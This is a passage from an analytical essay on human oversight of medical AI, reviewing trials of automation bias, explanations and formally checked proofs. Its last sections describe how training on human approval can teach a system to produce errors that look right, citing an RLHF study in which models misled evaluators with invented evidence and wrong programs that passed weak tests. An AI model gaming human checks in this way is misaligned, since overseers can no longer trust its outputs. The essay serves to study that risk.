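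Buijsman's second example is breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram separately, and if either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested whether an AI could replace one of the first two readers. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's results. The researchers could then work out what different combinations of readers would have found:

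| First readers | Women with a suspicious reading | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found 11 more cancers than two radiologists did, with 73 fewer recalls. The radiologist and the AI had the same images, so their data were not independent, but they formed their judgements separately and noticed different things. The AI alone flagged 19 of the 269 cancers.

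However, only the first readings were independent. Buijsman rightly points out that the AI didn't influence a radiologist's decision to flag a case, but the decision to recall a woman came later, and the radiologists who made it could see the AI's score and its outline of any suspicious area. If anything, they seem to have discounted this information. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that when only the AI had flagged an image, the radiologists were less inclined to recall the woman because they knew two colleagues had found nothing. In ordinary use, with one radiologist and an AI, they would know that only one colleague had found nothing, and might give the AI more weight.

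A woman's diagnosis is more independent of the AI than the decision to recall her. Once recalled, she has further scans and, if doctors still suspect cancer, a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the tissue. These tests provide new data and use a different method, so doctors can explain why she needs treatment without mentioning the AI. But if the radiologist and the AI both classify her mammogram as normal, she gets no further tests. The only human grounds for reassuring her are then one radiologist's reading, where previously there would have been two.

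Less independent designs can also improve results. In another Swedish trial, with 105,934 women, an AI scored about 53,000 of the women's mammograms from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the others. The score therefore determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and a cancer that the AI badly underrated would get only one reader. Even so, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, than the group given standard screening. The trial didn't compare this design with separate readings, so it doesn't show which is better.

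### A machine that suggests tests

The third example is a tool for the sepsis doctor herself. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), Zhang, Yu and colleagues interviewed six clinicians whose hospital used a widely sold system that scored patients' risk of sepsis. All six ignored it. One said its alerts in the emergency department usually came three to four hours after staff had identified the case themselves. The clinicians wanted help earlier, in deciding which tests to order.

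Zhang and colleagues therefore built a prototype called SepsisLab, which predicts a patient's risk over the next four hours and suggests up to five laboratory tests. To choose them, it first fills in the missing test results at random many times and measures how widely the predictions vary. Call this spread *U*. Then, for each missing test *i*, it draws 500 plausible results, measures the spread that would remain after each one, and takes the average, *U*ᵢ. The best test is the one that would reduce the spread most:

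*i*\* = arg max (*U* − *U*ᵢ)

On old intensive-care records, the model had an AUC of 0.79 without any laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the program selected.

Buijsman writes that the tool gives no direct recommendation on whether a patient has sepsis, so a doctor can explain her diagnosis entirely by the test results. But the screen also shows the patient's current risk score and its predicted course, and colours the patients in the list green, yellow or red. The doctor therefore sees something very like a diagnosis before she has the results. Hiding the score would bring the tool closer to Buijsman's description. No one knows yet whether the tool improves diagnosis. The same six clinicians tried the prototype on ten old cases and liked it, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure their accuracy.

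Even with the score hidden, the machine would influence the outcome by choosing what the doctor looks for. One of the clinicians said of the tool's requests, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". The formula favours tests that would settle the model's estimate of one illness. If the man actually has a blood clot in his lungs, which can also cause low blood pressure and raised lactate, nothing in the formula would lead the program to suggest the scan that would reveal it. The doctor could order every test on the list and get genuine results that fit sepsis, without anyone looking for the clot. Her grounds would be independent in content, but the machine would have selected them.

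A shortcut could make this worse. SepsisLab asks for more tests only when its uncertainty, *e*, is above a threshold. For a predicted probability of sepsis *p*,

*e* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

With logarithms to base 2, *e* is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0.19 when *p* is 97%. If a model like this had learned to rely on the ward code, and the code raised its estimate for the man on the surgical ward to 97%, it might not request any tests. The doctor would get the least help in finding independent grounds when the model was confidently wrong.

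A machine can still be useful in directing the doctor's attention. For example, an alert may lead her to notice a slow rise in heart rate, a real sign of infection that she had missed. The problem arises when she sees only the evidence that bears on the machine's hypothesis. She can reduce this problem by listing possible diagnoses herself before she looks at the suggested tests, although Buijsman acknowledges that this requires her to stay good at choosing tests.

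Another remedy is to let the doctor propose the hypotheses. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) recommends "pre-conclusive" tools, which help people reason but leave the conclusion to them. It cites Miller's proposal for a system that gives evidence for and against whatever the human is considering, instead of a recommendation. This keeps the machine from narrowing the search, but it doesn't help a doctor who never thinks of a blood clot.

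Some evidence suggests that withholding recommendations can lead to worse decisions. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, clinicians made better decisions in time-critical cases when an AI gave them both a summary of the relevant information and a recommendation. The summary alone made no significant difference to their diagnostic accuracy. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure may look for evidence that supports their first idea, and that a conflicting recommendation challenges that idea in a way a summary doesn't. A hospital that follows Buijsman's advice too strictly may therefore lose part of the benefit of the system. A ranked list of several diagnoses, with the evidence against each, might be a reasonable compromise, since it could include the blood clot without telling the doctor what to conclude.

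### Answers that anyone can check

The doctor's difficulties would disappear if each recommendation came with a certificate, an object that lets anyone check an answer without knowing how the machine found it. Suppose a machine reports that 8,051 is not prime and gives 83 and 97 as its factors. Anyone can multiply them and get 8,051, whether the machine searched carefully or guessed, and even if the person checking is already convinced that it is right. With a good certificate, the method of checking is so independent of the machine that the person's judgement doesn't need to be.

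A mathematical proof is a certificate too, but people who check long proofs by hand often miss errors. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean, a tool that reduces the need for repeated manual checks. A mathematician or a machine writes the proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks each step. Readers have to trust the kernel, but not whoever wrote the proof.

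Lean can check a proof before any mathematician has reviewed it. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, describes 249 pages of mathematics released with Lean proofs before peer review had begun. The post contrasts this with May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. OpenAI sent that proof privately to independent mathematicians, who had to check it themselves.

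The kernel checks every step of the particular proof, so readers don't have to rely on a machine's track record. As with the theorem about knots, they also don't need to know how anyone found the proof.

People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. Take the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In ordinary notation, it is:

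if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function and *s* is a complex number. If someone accidentally wrote a version that covered only numbers with a real part above 1, it would be easy to prove, because the function is never zero there. Lean would accept the proof, but it would be worthless. A person has to catch that kind of mistake, but she only needs to read the statement and the definitions behind it, not the proof. In the release that noze describes, she would have twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. For the Riemann hypothesis, she could also compare the statement with an existing one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on a project that included a formal statement of the hypothesis in its work for Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

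### Why most recommendations have no certificate

A human can check parts of some safety-critical recommendations independently of the machine. A nurse can recalculate a dose that depends on a patient's weight, and a hospital manager can check that a proposed schedule doesn't put two operations in the same theatre. But when a sepsis system recommends giving a man antibiotics now, it is making a claim about the world that no set of axioms can settle. A proof could establish that the system had applied its rules correctly to the man's record, but not that the blood sample was his or that the rules were medically sound. In 1979, NORAD's computers displayed an attack that wasn't happening, and a proof that they had processed their input correctly could still have been valid.

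The best available check may also take too long. Zhang and colleagues describe the blood culture as the gold standard for sepsis, but it takes at least eight hours, and a patient can die within a few hours of the first symptoms. If the doctor gives antibiotics at once and the man recovers, she still may not know whether he needed them, because she can't see what would have happened to him without them.

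Some questions have no clear answer to check a machine's output against. Lin considers AI less risky in nuclear planning when people have time to review its output and can compare it with a "clear ground truth". A planner can spend weeks checking a missile's proposed flight path against maps and fuel limits. A leader judging whether an adversary intends to attack has no comparable test, and may learn the answer too late to act on it.

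## How well do people catch bad recommendations?

Few safety-critical recommendations come with a certificate, so the indirect reading usually relies on the doctor to notice when she has no good reason to follow the machine. How well this protects her patients depends on how often she rejects bad recommendations and how often she mistakenly rejects good ones.

### The arithmetic of checking

Let *p* be the share of a system's recommendations that are right. A doctor looks for her own justification for each one and accepts it if she finds one. She does so with probability *a* when the recommendation is right and *b* when it is wrong. Among the recommendations she accepts, the share that are wrong is

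error rate = (1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In an invented set of 1,000 sepsis alerts, 900 are right and 100 are wrong, so *p* is 0.9. A careful doctor accepts 80% of the right alerts (*a* = 0.8) and 20% of the wrong ones (*b* = 0.2). She therefore accepts 720 right alerts and 20 wrong ones, so 2.7% of the alerts she accepts are wrong. Another doctor is anchored, meaning that seeing the alert has already pulled her judgement towards it. She accepts 95% of the right alerts (*a* = 0.95) and 70% of the wrong ones (*b* = 0.7), so 7.6% of the 925 alerts she accepts are wrong.

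On the direct reading, the doctor must instead check what each alert is based on. Suppose 180 of the 1,000 alerts rest on a shortcut such as the ward code, and 100 of these happen to be right and 80 wrong. The other 820 rest on real signs of illness, and only 20 of them are wrong. A third doctor gets an explanation of each alert's basis and rejects any alert that seems to rest on a shortcut. She catches 75% of the shortcut alerts and wrongly suspects 5% of the others. She therefore accepts 45 shortcut alerts, 20 of them wrong, and 779 others, 19 of them wrong. Of the 824 alerts she accepts, 4.7% are wrong.

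Now the hospital reorganises its beds, and every alert that rests on the ward code becomes wrong. All three doctors make more mistakes:

| Who checks | Alerts accepted | Right alerts rejected | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| Careful doctor, using her own grounds | 740 | 180 | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Anchored doctor, using her own grounds | 925 | 45 | 7.6% | 15.6% |
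| Doctor who checks the basis | 824 | 115 | 4.7% | 7.8% |

The careful doctor does better than the doctor who checks the basis, both before and after the change, and the anchored doctor does worse. The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

wrong : right among accepted = (1 − *p*)/*p* × *b*/*a*

A human check therefore improves on the machine only to the extent that *b* is smaller than *a*. The ratio *b*/*a* is 0.25 for the careful doctor and 0.74 for the anchored one. A doctor using her own grounds would need a ratio of about 0.45 before the change and 0.34 after it to match the doctor who checks the basis. The change weakens the check on the basis less because that doctor was already rejecting most of the shortcut alerts, including the ones that were right.

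The error rate doesn't count the patients whose alerts a doctor wrongly rejects. The careful doctor rejects 180 correct alerts, and unless she orders more tests, some of those patients may go without antibiotics they need. Leaving sepsis untreated could easily do more harm than 20 unnecessary prescriptions.

The 75% and 5% in this example are guesses. They may be too optimistic, because current methods rarely give a doctor a faithful account of what a large model based its recommendation on. Researchers have measured *a* and *b*, or something close to them, in several recent experiments.

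### Trials with doctors and language models

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others saw the output of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

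Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same diagnosis as the model at least 90% of the time when the model was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. In the example of 1,000 alerts, those rates would leave about 3.6% of the accepted alerts wrong, close to the careful doctor's result. Radiologists who saw the ranked list agreed with its first entry 75% to 88% of the time when it was right and 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates would leave 7% to 11% of the accepted alerts wrong, at worst slightly more than if nobody had checked.

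Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ranked list of five options seems complete, so people stop looking for a sixth. The lists in this trial gave a short justification for each diagnosis, and might work better if they also gave the evidence against it. The comparison between the groups is imperfect, because the model's first choice was wrong in seven cases when it produced a list and in only four when it reasoned step by step. Radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes without any help.

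Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only a single diagnosis. But the single-diagnosis group agreed with wrong diagnoses just as rarely, 25% to 31% of the time. Part of the reasoning group's advantage came from the model, which was right more often when it reasoned this way. The researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning in cases where all three forms of the model's output were right or all three were wrong, but they did find one in another analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy.

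*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so these doctors should have been unusually hard to mislead. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors who had error-free suggestions.

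If the whole difference of about 14 points came from the three altered cases, accuracy in those cases was about 29 points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so a planted error may have misled around 40% of those who saw it. This rough estimate of *b* is about twice the careful doctor's 0.2.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases, in which someone has already gathered the facts and no patient is at risk. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes the same point about most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, is more reassuring. It compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A program used to tell the two sets apart did little better than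 chance, so the doctors were probably not just copying the chatbot's conclusions. But similar notes don't show whether the doctors caught its mistakes.

### When the machine supplies the grounds

The indirect reading allows a machine to point out grounds for its recommendation, as long as those grounds would hold without the machine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested such a system, CORA, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and cites the passages it used. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

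This average combines good changes of mind with bad ones. When a doctor had been wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time. These figures are like *a* and *b*, except that they cover only cases in which the doctor and the machine disagreed. Both depended heavily on whether the doctor thought that at least one passage supported CORA:

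| | Adopted CORA's right answer | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A passage seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No passage seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The ratio of the second rate to the first was 0.24 without apparent support, about the same as the careful doctor's. With apparent support it was 0.85, so the doctors barely distinguished good advice from bad.

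It was reasonable for the doctors to trust the passages. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors saw support for its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer, and the doctors couldn't reliably tell when a passage did establish it. In each of the 15 cases where a doctor gave up a right answer, she had a published source that she thought supported the wrong one, so she would have believed she was following a hospital rule that required independent grounds.

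The 65% is imprecise because it comes from only 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't control which passages looked supportive, and the doctors judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages generously and used them partly to rationalise accepting it. To measure how much the passages themselves matter, researchers would have to randomly assign good and bad passages to right and wrong answers.

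### Do explanations help people tell right from wrong?

Explaining the basis for a machine's recommendation might protect people better, since it could reveal that the recommendation rests on a shortcut. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes the closest test with clinicians, a 2023 study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave them written cases with recommendations from a systematically biased AI. The recommendations made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. This gives little reason to expect that a doctor shown such an explanation would catch 75% of shortcuts.

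Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation. They asked 623 people without medical training to say whether moles in photographs were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless. Each person judged 12 photographs, with and without the help of an AI that was right about ten of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced it, or similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation in plain language. The table shows how each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

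| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations raised average accuracy by 7.7 points, more than any other kind, but only because the AI was usually right. On these figures, they would have lowered average accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 61% of the time. A hospital that tested such a system before its shortcuts failed would see the gain in accuracy but not the risk of a later loss.

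A separate language model wrote the explanations by looking at the photograph and making a case for whatever the AI predicted, so they weren't faithful accounts of how the AI reached its prediction. When the AI wrongly called a harmless mole a melanoma, the language model described the mole as asymmetrical and irregular, which are textbook signs of melanoma. The experiment therefore shows the effect of plausible explanations, and faithful ones might have done less harm.

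Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care doctors to name up to three possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. Wrong advice with a written explanation did not make the doctors less accurate, which the researchers interpret as resilience. But the doctors had little accuracy to lose, since working alone they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence of resilience. The students deferred noticeably more to wrong advice, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the doctors did best with a prediction and no explanation.

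Other experiments show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations slightly increased how often people relied on the AI appropriately, but did not help them reject bad advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so *b* was about 0.6 either way. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were more likely to adopt right advice with example-based explanations than with feature-based ones, but less likely to keep their own right answer when the advice was wrong.

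Explanations seem to help more when they make an answer easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviewed earlier experiments and found that explanations had rarely led people to follow right advice and reject wrong advice. It argued that an explanation is useful only if it lets a person verify the answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites 2023 research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, anyone can follow a route drawn through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall. Such an explanation works rather like a certificate, so it serves the indirect reading.

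Giving people better information about the problem itself may be enough. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) asked volunteers to decide whether a spacecraft should land a probe on Mars. Each volunteer studied charts of the planned descent and made a decision, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. The AI was right only 60% of the time, and it failed in particular weather conditions. Some volunteers got a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation, some got information about the weather, navigation and angle of entry, some got both and some got neither.

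The volunteers made the right decision about 70% of the time without help, and about 80% of the time with either kind of help or both. Even with help, they went along with the AI in roughly 40% of the cases where it was wrong. Those who had only the explanation changed their minds to match the AI slightly more often, while those who had the information were better at working out when it failed. The explanations had an advantage here that they might not have in a hospital, because when the AI was wrong, its explanation cited readings that were ambiguous or contradicted its advice. The results for volunteers with no help, and for those with only the information, came from earlier experiments, so the researchers didn't assign people to all the groups at random.

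For the sepsis doctor, the equivalent would be a clear display of the man's temperature, blood pressure and lactate over time. It would give her independent grounds directly, and the hospital could provide it even if nobody could explain the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers limited support for this. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI less, and people who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted the AI may have turned to the evidence for that reason.

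### Seeing the machine's answer first

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions "automation bias". It leads people to follow bad advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. The formula for the error rate covers only bad advice. If the sepsis system doesn't alert the doctor to a seriously ill patient, she has no recommendation to justify or reject, so neither reading of an explainability requirement applies.

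Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of its size. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy fell steeply on those 12:

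| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have noticed how much they differed.

People also anchor on advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice made people significantly less accurate under either label. A doctor who replaced the sepsis system with a colleague's opinion would therefore still need her own reasons for acting on that opinion.

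One possible remedy is to have the doctor decide before she sees the alert. Xu and colleagues had some participants judge each photograph first and others see the AI's suggestion first. When the AI was wrong, the doctors and the untrained participants did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. Columbia DBMI adds that doctors deferred especially strongly when that first suggestion came with a written explanation.

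A trial with 70 American doctors complicates this advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis and then compared it with the doctor's. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and others saw it afterwards. The doctors scored 75% without AI, 85% when they saw its opinion first and 82% when they saw it afterwards, and the difference between the last two scores could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

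The two results are compatible. Xu and colleagues' finding about order concerns cases in which the AI was wrong. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI scored 87% on its own, better than the doctors, so moving towards its answer usually helped. Seeing the machine's answer first seems to raise both *a* and *b*. This improves the average when the machine is very accurate, but makes doctors less likely to catch its mistakes. Even when the doctors answered first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's opinion, although they rose in 52.

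Letting the doctor go first created another problem, because she then gave the AI her diagnoses along with the case, and it often repeated them. In a sample of cases where the AI had gone first, its output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses only 3% of the time. When the doctor had gone first, it included all three 48% of the time, even though the AI had instructions to disregard her views.

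Warnings may work better than changing the order. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in standard tests, and a traffic light for each case that showed how accurate three other language models rated the suggestion. These doctors' scores for diagnostic reasoning were 7.6 points higher than the other doctors' scores.

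The traffic light showed the doctors which suggestions to check more closely, but it didn't explain the basis of any suggestion or give medical grounds for a diagnosis. The test was an easy one, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's suggestions and nothing would have led the other three models to make the same ones. If all four models had learned the same shortcut, the light would probably have been green.

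### When people reject good advice

People also ignore machines that are right. Buijsman describes a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, who paid people for each hotel review they correctly classified as honest or deceptive. The participants decided first, saw the answer of an AI that was 86% accurate, and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Their final answers were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than those of people who had no AI (55.5%). Deciding first kept their judgement independent of the AI's, but in this task their judgement was hardly better than chance.

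Doctors can also fail to benefit from a machine that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 50 doctors, some of whom had access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone.

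In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors turned down enough good advice that they would have done better by accepting CORA's answer every time they disagreed with it. In 219 cases, either the doctor or CORA, but not both, was right at first. CORA was right in 171 of these cases, while the doctors' final answers were right in 141, or 30 fewer.

This is a serious argument for relying on a track record, which satisfies neither reading. When a machine is much better than the person checking it, requiring her to act only on her own grounds can lose more correct answers than it saves. But this holds only while the machine stays that good. If CORA's answers had started to fail, the doctors would have needed the same independence that lost them those 30 answers.

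People don't adjust their trust closely to a machine's accuracy either. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people told that it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. Seeing the model's actual performance had a clearer effect. So a hospital can't assume that printing an error rate beside each alert will make doctors suitably cautious, although Qazi and colleagues' results suggest it may help when combined with a warning about the particular case.

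People can make worse decisions with a more accurate machine. Buijsman reports a 2022 experiment in which Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks, which suggests they had stopped checking.

The formula shows how this can happen. When the system is right 90% of the time, 2.7% of the alerts the careful doctor accepts are wrong. Suppose the hospital buys a system that is right 95% of the time, and she relaxes until her *a* and *b* match the anchored doctor's. She will then accept about 903 of every 950 right alerts and 35 of every 50 wrong ones, so 3.7% of the alerts she accepts will be wrong. Although the new system makes half as many mistakes, more of them reach patients. She also rejects fewer right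 alerts, which benefits some patients.

This also makes experimental results hard to apply to hospitals. In the trials with planted errors, some doctors received suggestions that were wrong half the time, and Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 wrong. A doctor who sees mistakes that often has reason to stay alert. If only one suggestion in a hundred were wrong, she might go weeks without seeing a mistake and be more likely to miss the next one.

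### Does the skill last?

All these measurements are of people who learned to make their own judgements before they had AI. If they lose that ability, both *a* and *b* will get worse, and the indirect reading will protect patients less each year, even if nobody changes the rule or the machine.

The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues reported on four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas. In examinations carried out without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

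That is a drop of about a fifth, but it may not all be due to lost skill. The researchers compared different patients at different times and did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive without a screen to prompt them, which is easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

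People who are still learning may never acquire the skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. The medical students in Xu and colleagues' study had less experience to draw on and deferred more to bad advice, which may show what happens when people don't acquire the skill.

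A modest decline would reverse the comparison between the two checks. If the careful doctor's *a* fell from 0.8 to 0.7 and her *b* rose from 0.2 to 0.35, she would reject 270 correct alerts instead of 180, and 5.3% of the alerts she accepted would be wrong, compared with 4.7% for the doctor who checks the basis. But the doctor who checks the basis needs medical skill too. Even if an explanation shows that an alert rests on a slow rise in heart rate, she still has to know whether that is a sign of infection.

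A hospital could have its doctors decide some cases without the system, to keep them in practice and to measure how accurate they are alone. It would have to test separately whether they catch bad alerts, for example by planting some in simulated patient records. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study could presumably rate most mammograms correctly by themselves, but when the suggestion they were shown was wrong, they rated the mammogram correctly less than half the time.

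## What changes when a machine is trained to win human approval?

A hospital could measure how often its doctors accept a mistake today by planting bad alerts in simulated records. That figure could go out of date even if the doctors stayed as skilled and attentive, because the machine might change. The sepsis system learned from records of which patients turned out to have sepsis. Suppose its developer starts retraining it on whether doctors accept its alerts, because that data is cheaper to collect.

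### How approval selects for errors that look right

The careful doctor accepts 80% of right alerts and 20% of wrong ones. The 20% is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose that 80 of every 100 wrong alerts are obvious errors, such as an alert for a patient with no signs of infection, and she accepts 5% of them. The other 20 look right, perhaps because the patient has an illness that resembles sepsis, and she accepts 80% of those. She then accepts 4 obvious errors and 16 that look right.

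Retraining makes the system more likely to produce whatever doctors accepted and less likely to produce whatever they rejected. A wrong alert that a doctor accepted earns the same reward as a right one. Obvious errors earn almost nothing, so they disappear, but either right alerts or more convincing errors could replace them:

| For every 1,000 alerts | Right | Obvious errors | Errors that look right | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
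|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 900 | 80 | 20 | 740 | 2.7% |
| The system learns to be right | 980 | 0 | 20 | 800 | 2.0% |
| The system learns to look right | 900 | 0 | 100 | 800 | 10% |

In the last row, the doctor accepts right and wrong alerts equally often, so her check no longer removes any errors. She applies the same standards as before and could honestly say she had grounds for every prescription. The developer can't see the problem in the acceptance figures either, because acceptance rises from 740 to 800 in both cases. Which case occurs depends on whether the system can more easily learn to produce correct alerts or convincing ones.

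### Do people accept more wrong answers?

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the chatbot until its answers get high predicted scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this kind of training affects the people who check the answers.

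They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer, and to write computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. Training raised the share of outputs that these evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly changed the share that were right. The evaluators also accepted many more of the wrong ones:

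| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. On the stories, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often.

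A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on part of this result. They examined the code and found that the software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that supplied the rewards never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether the answer was right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

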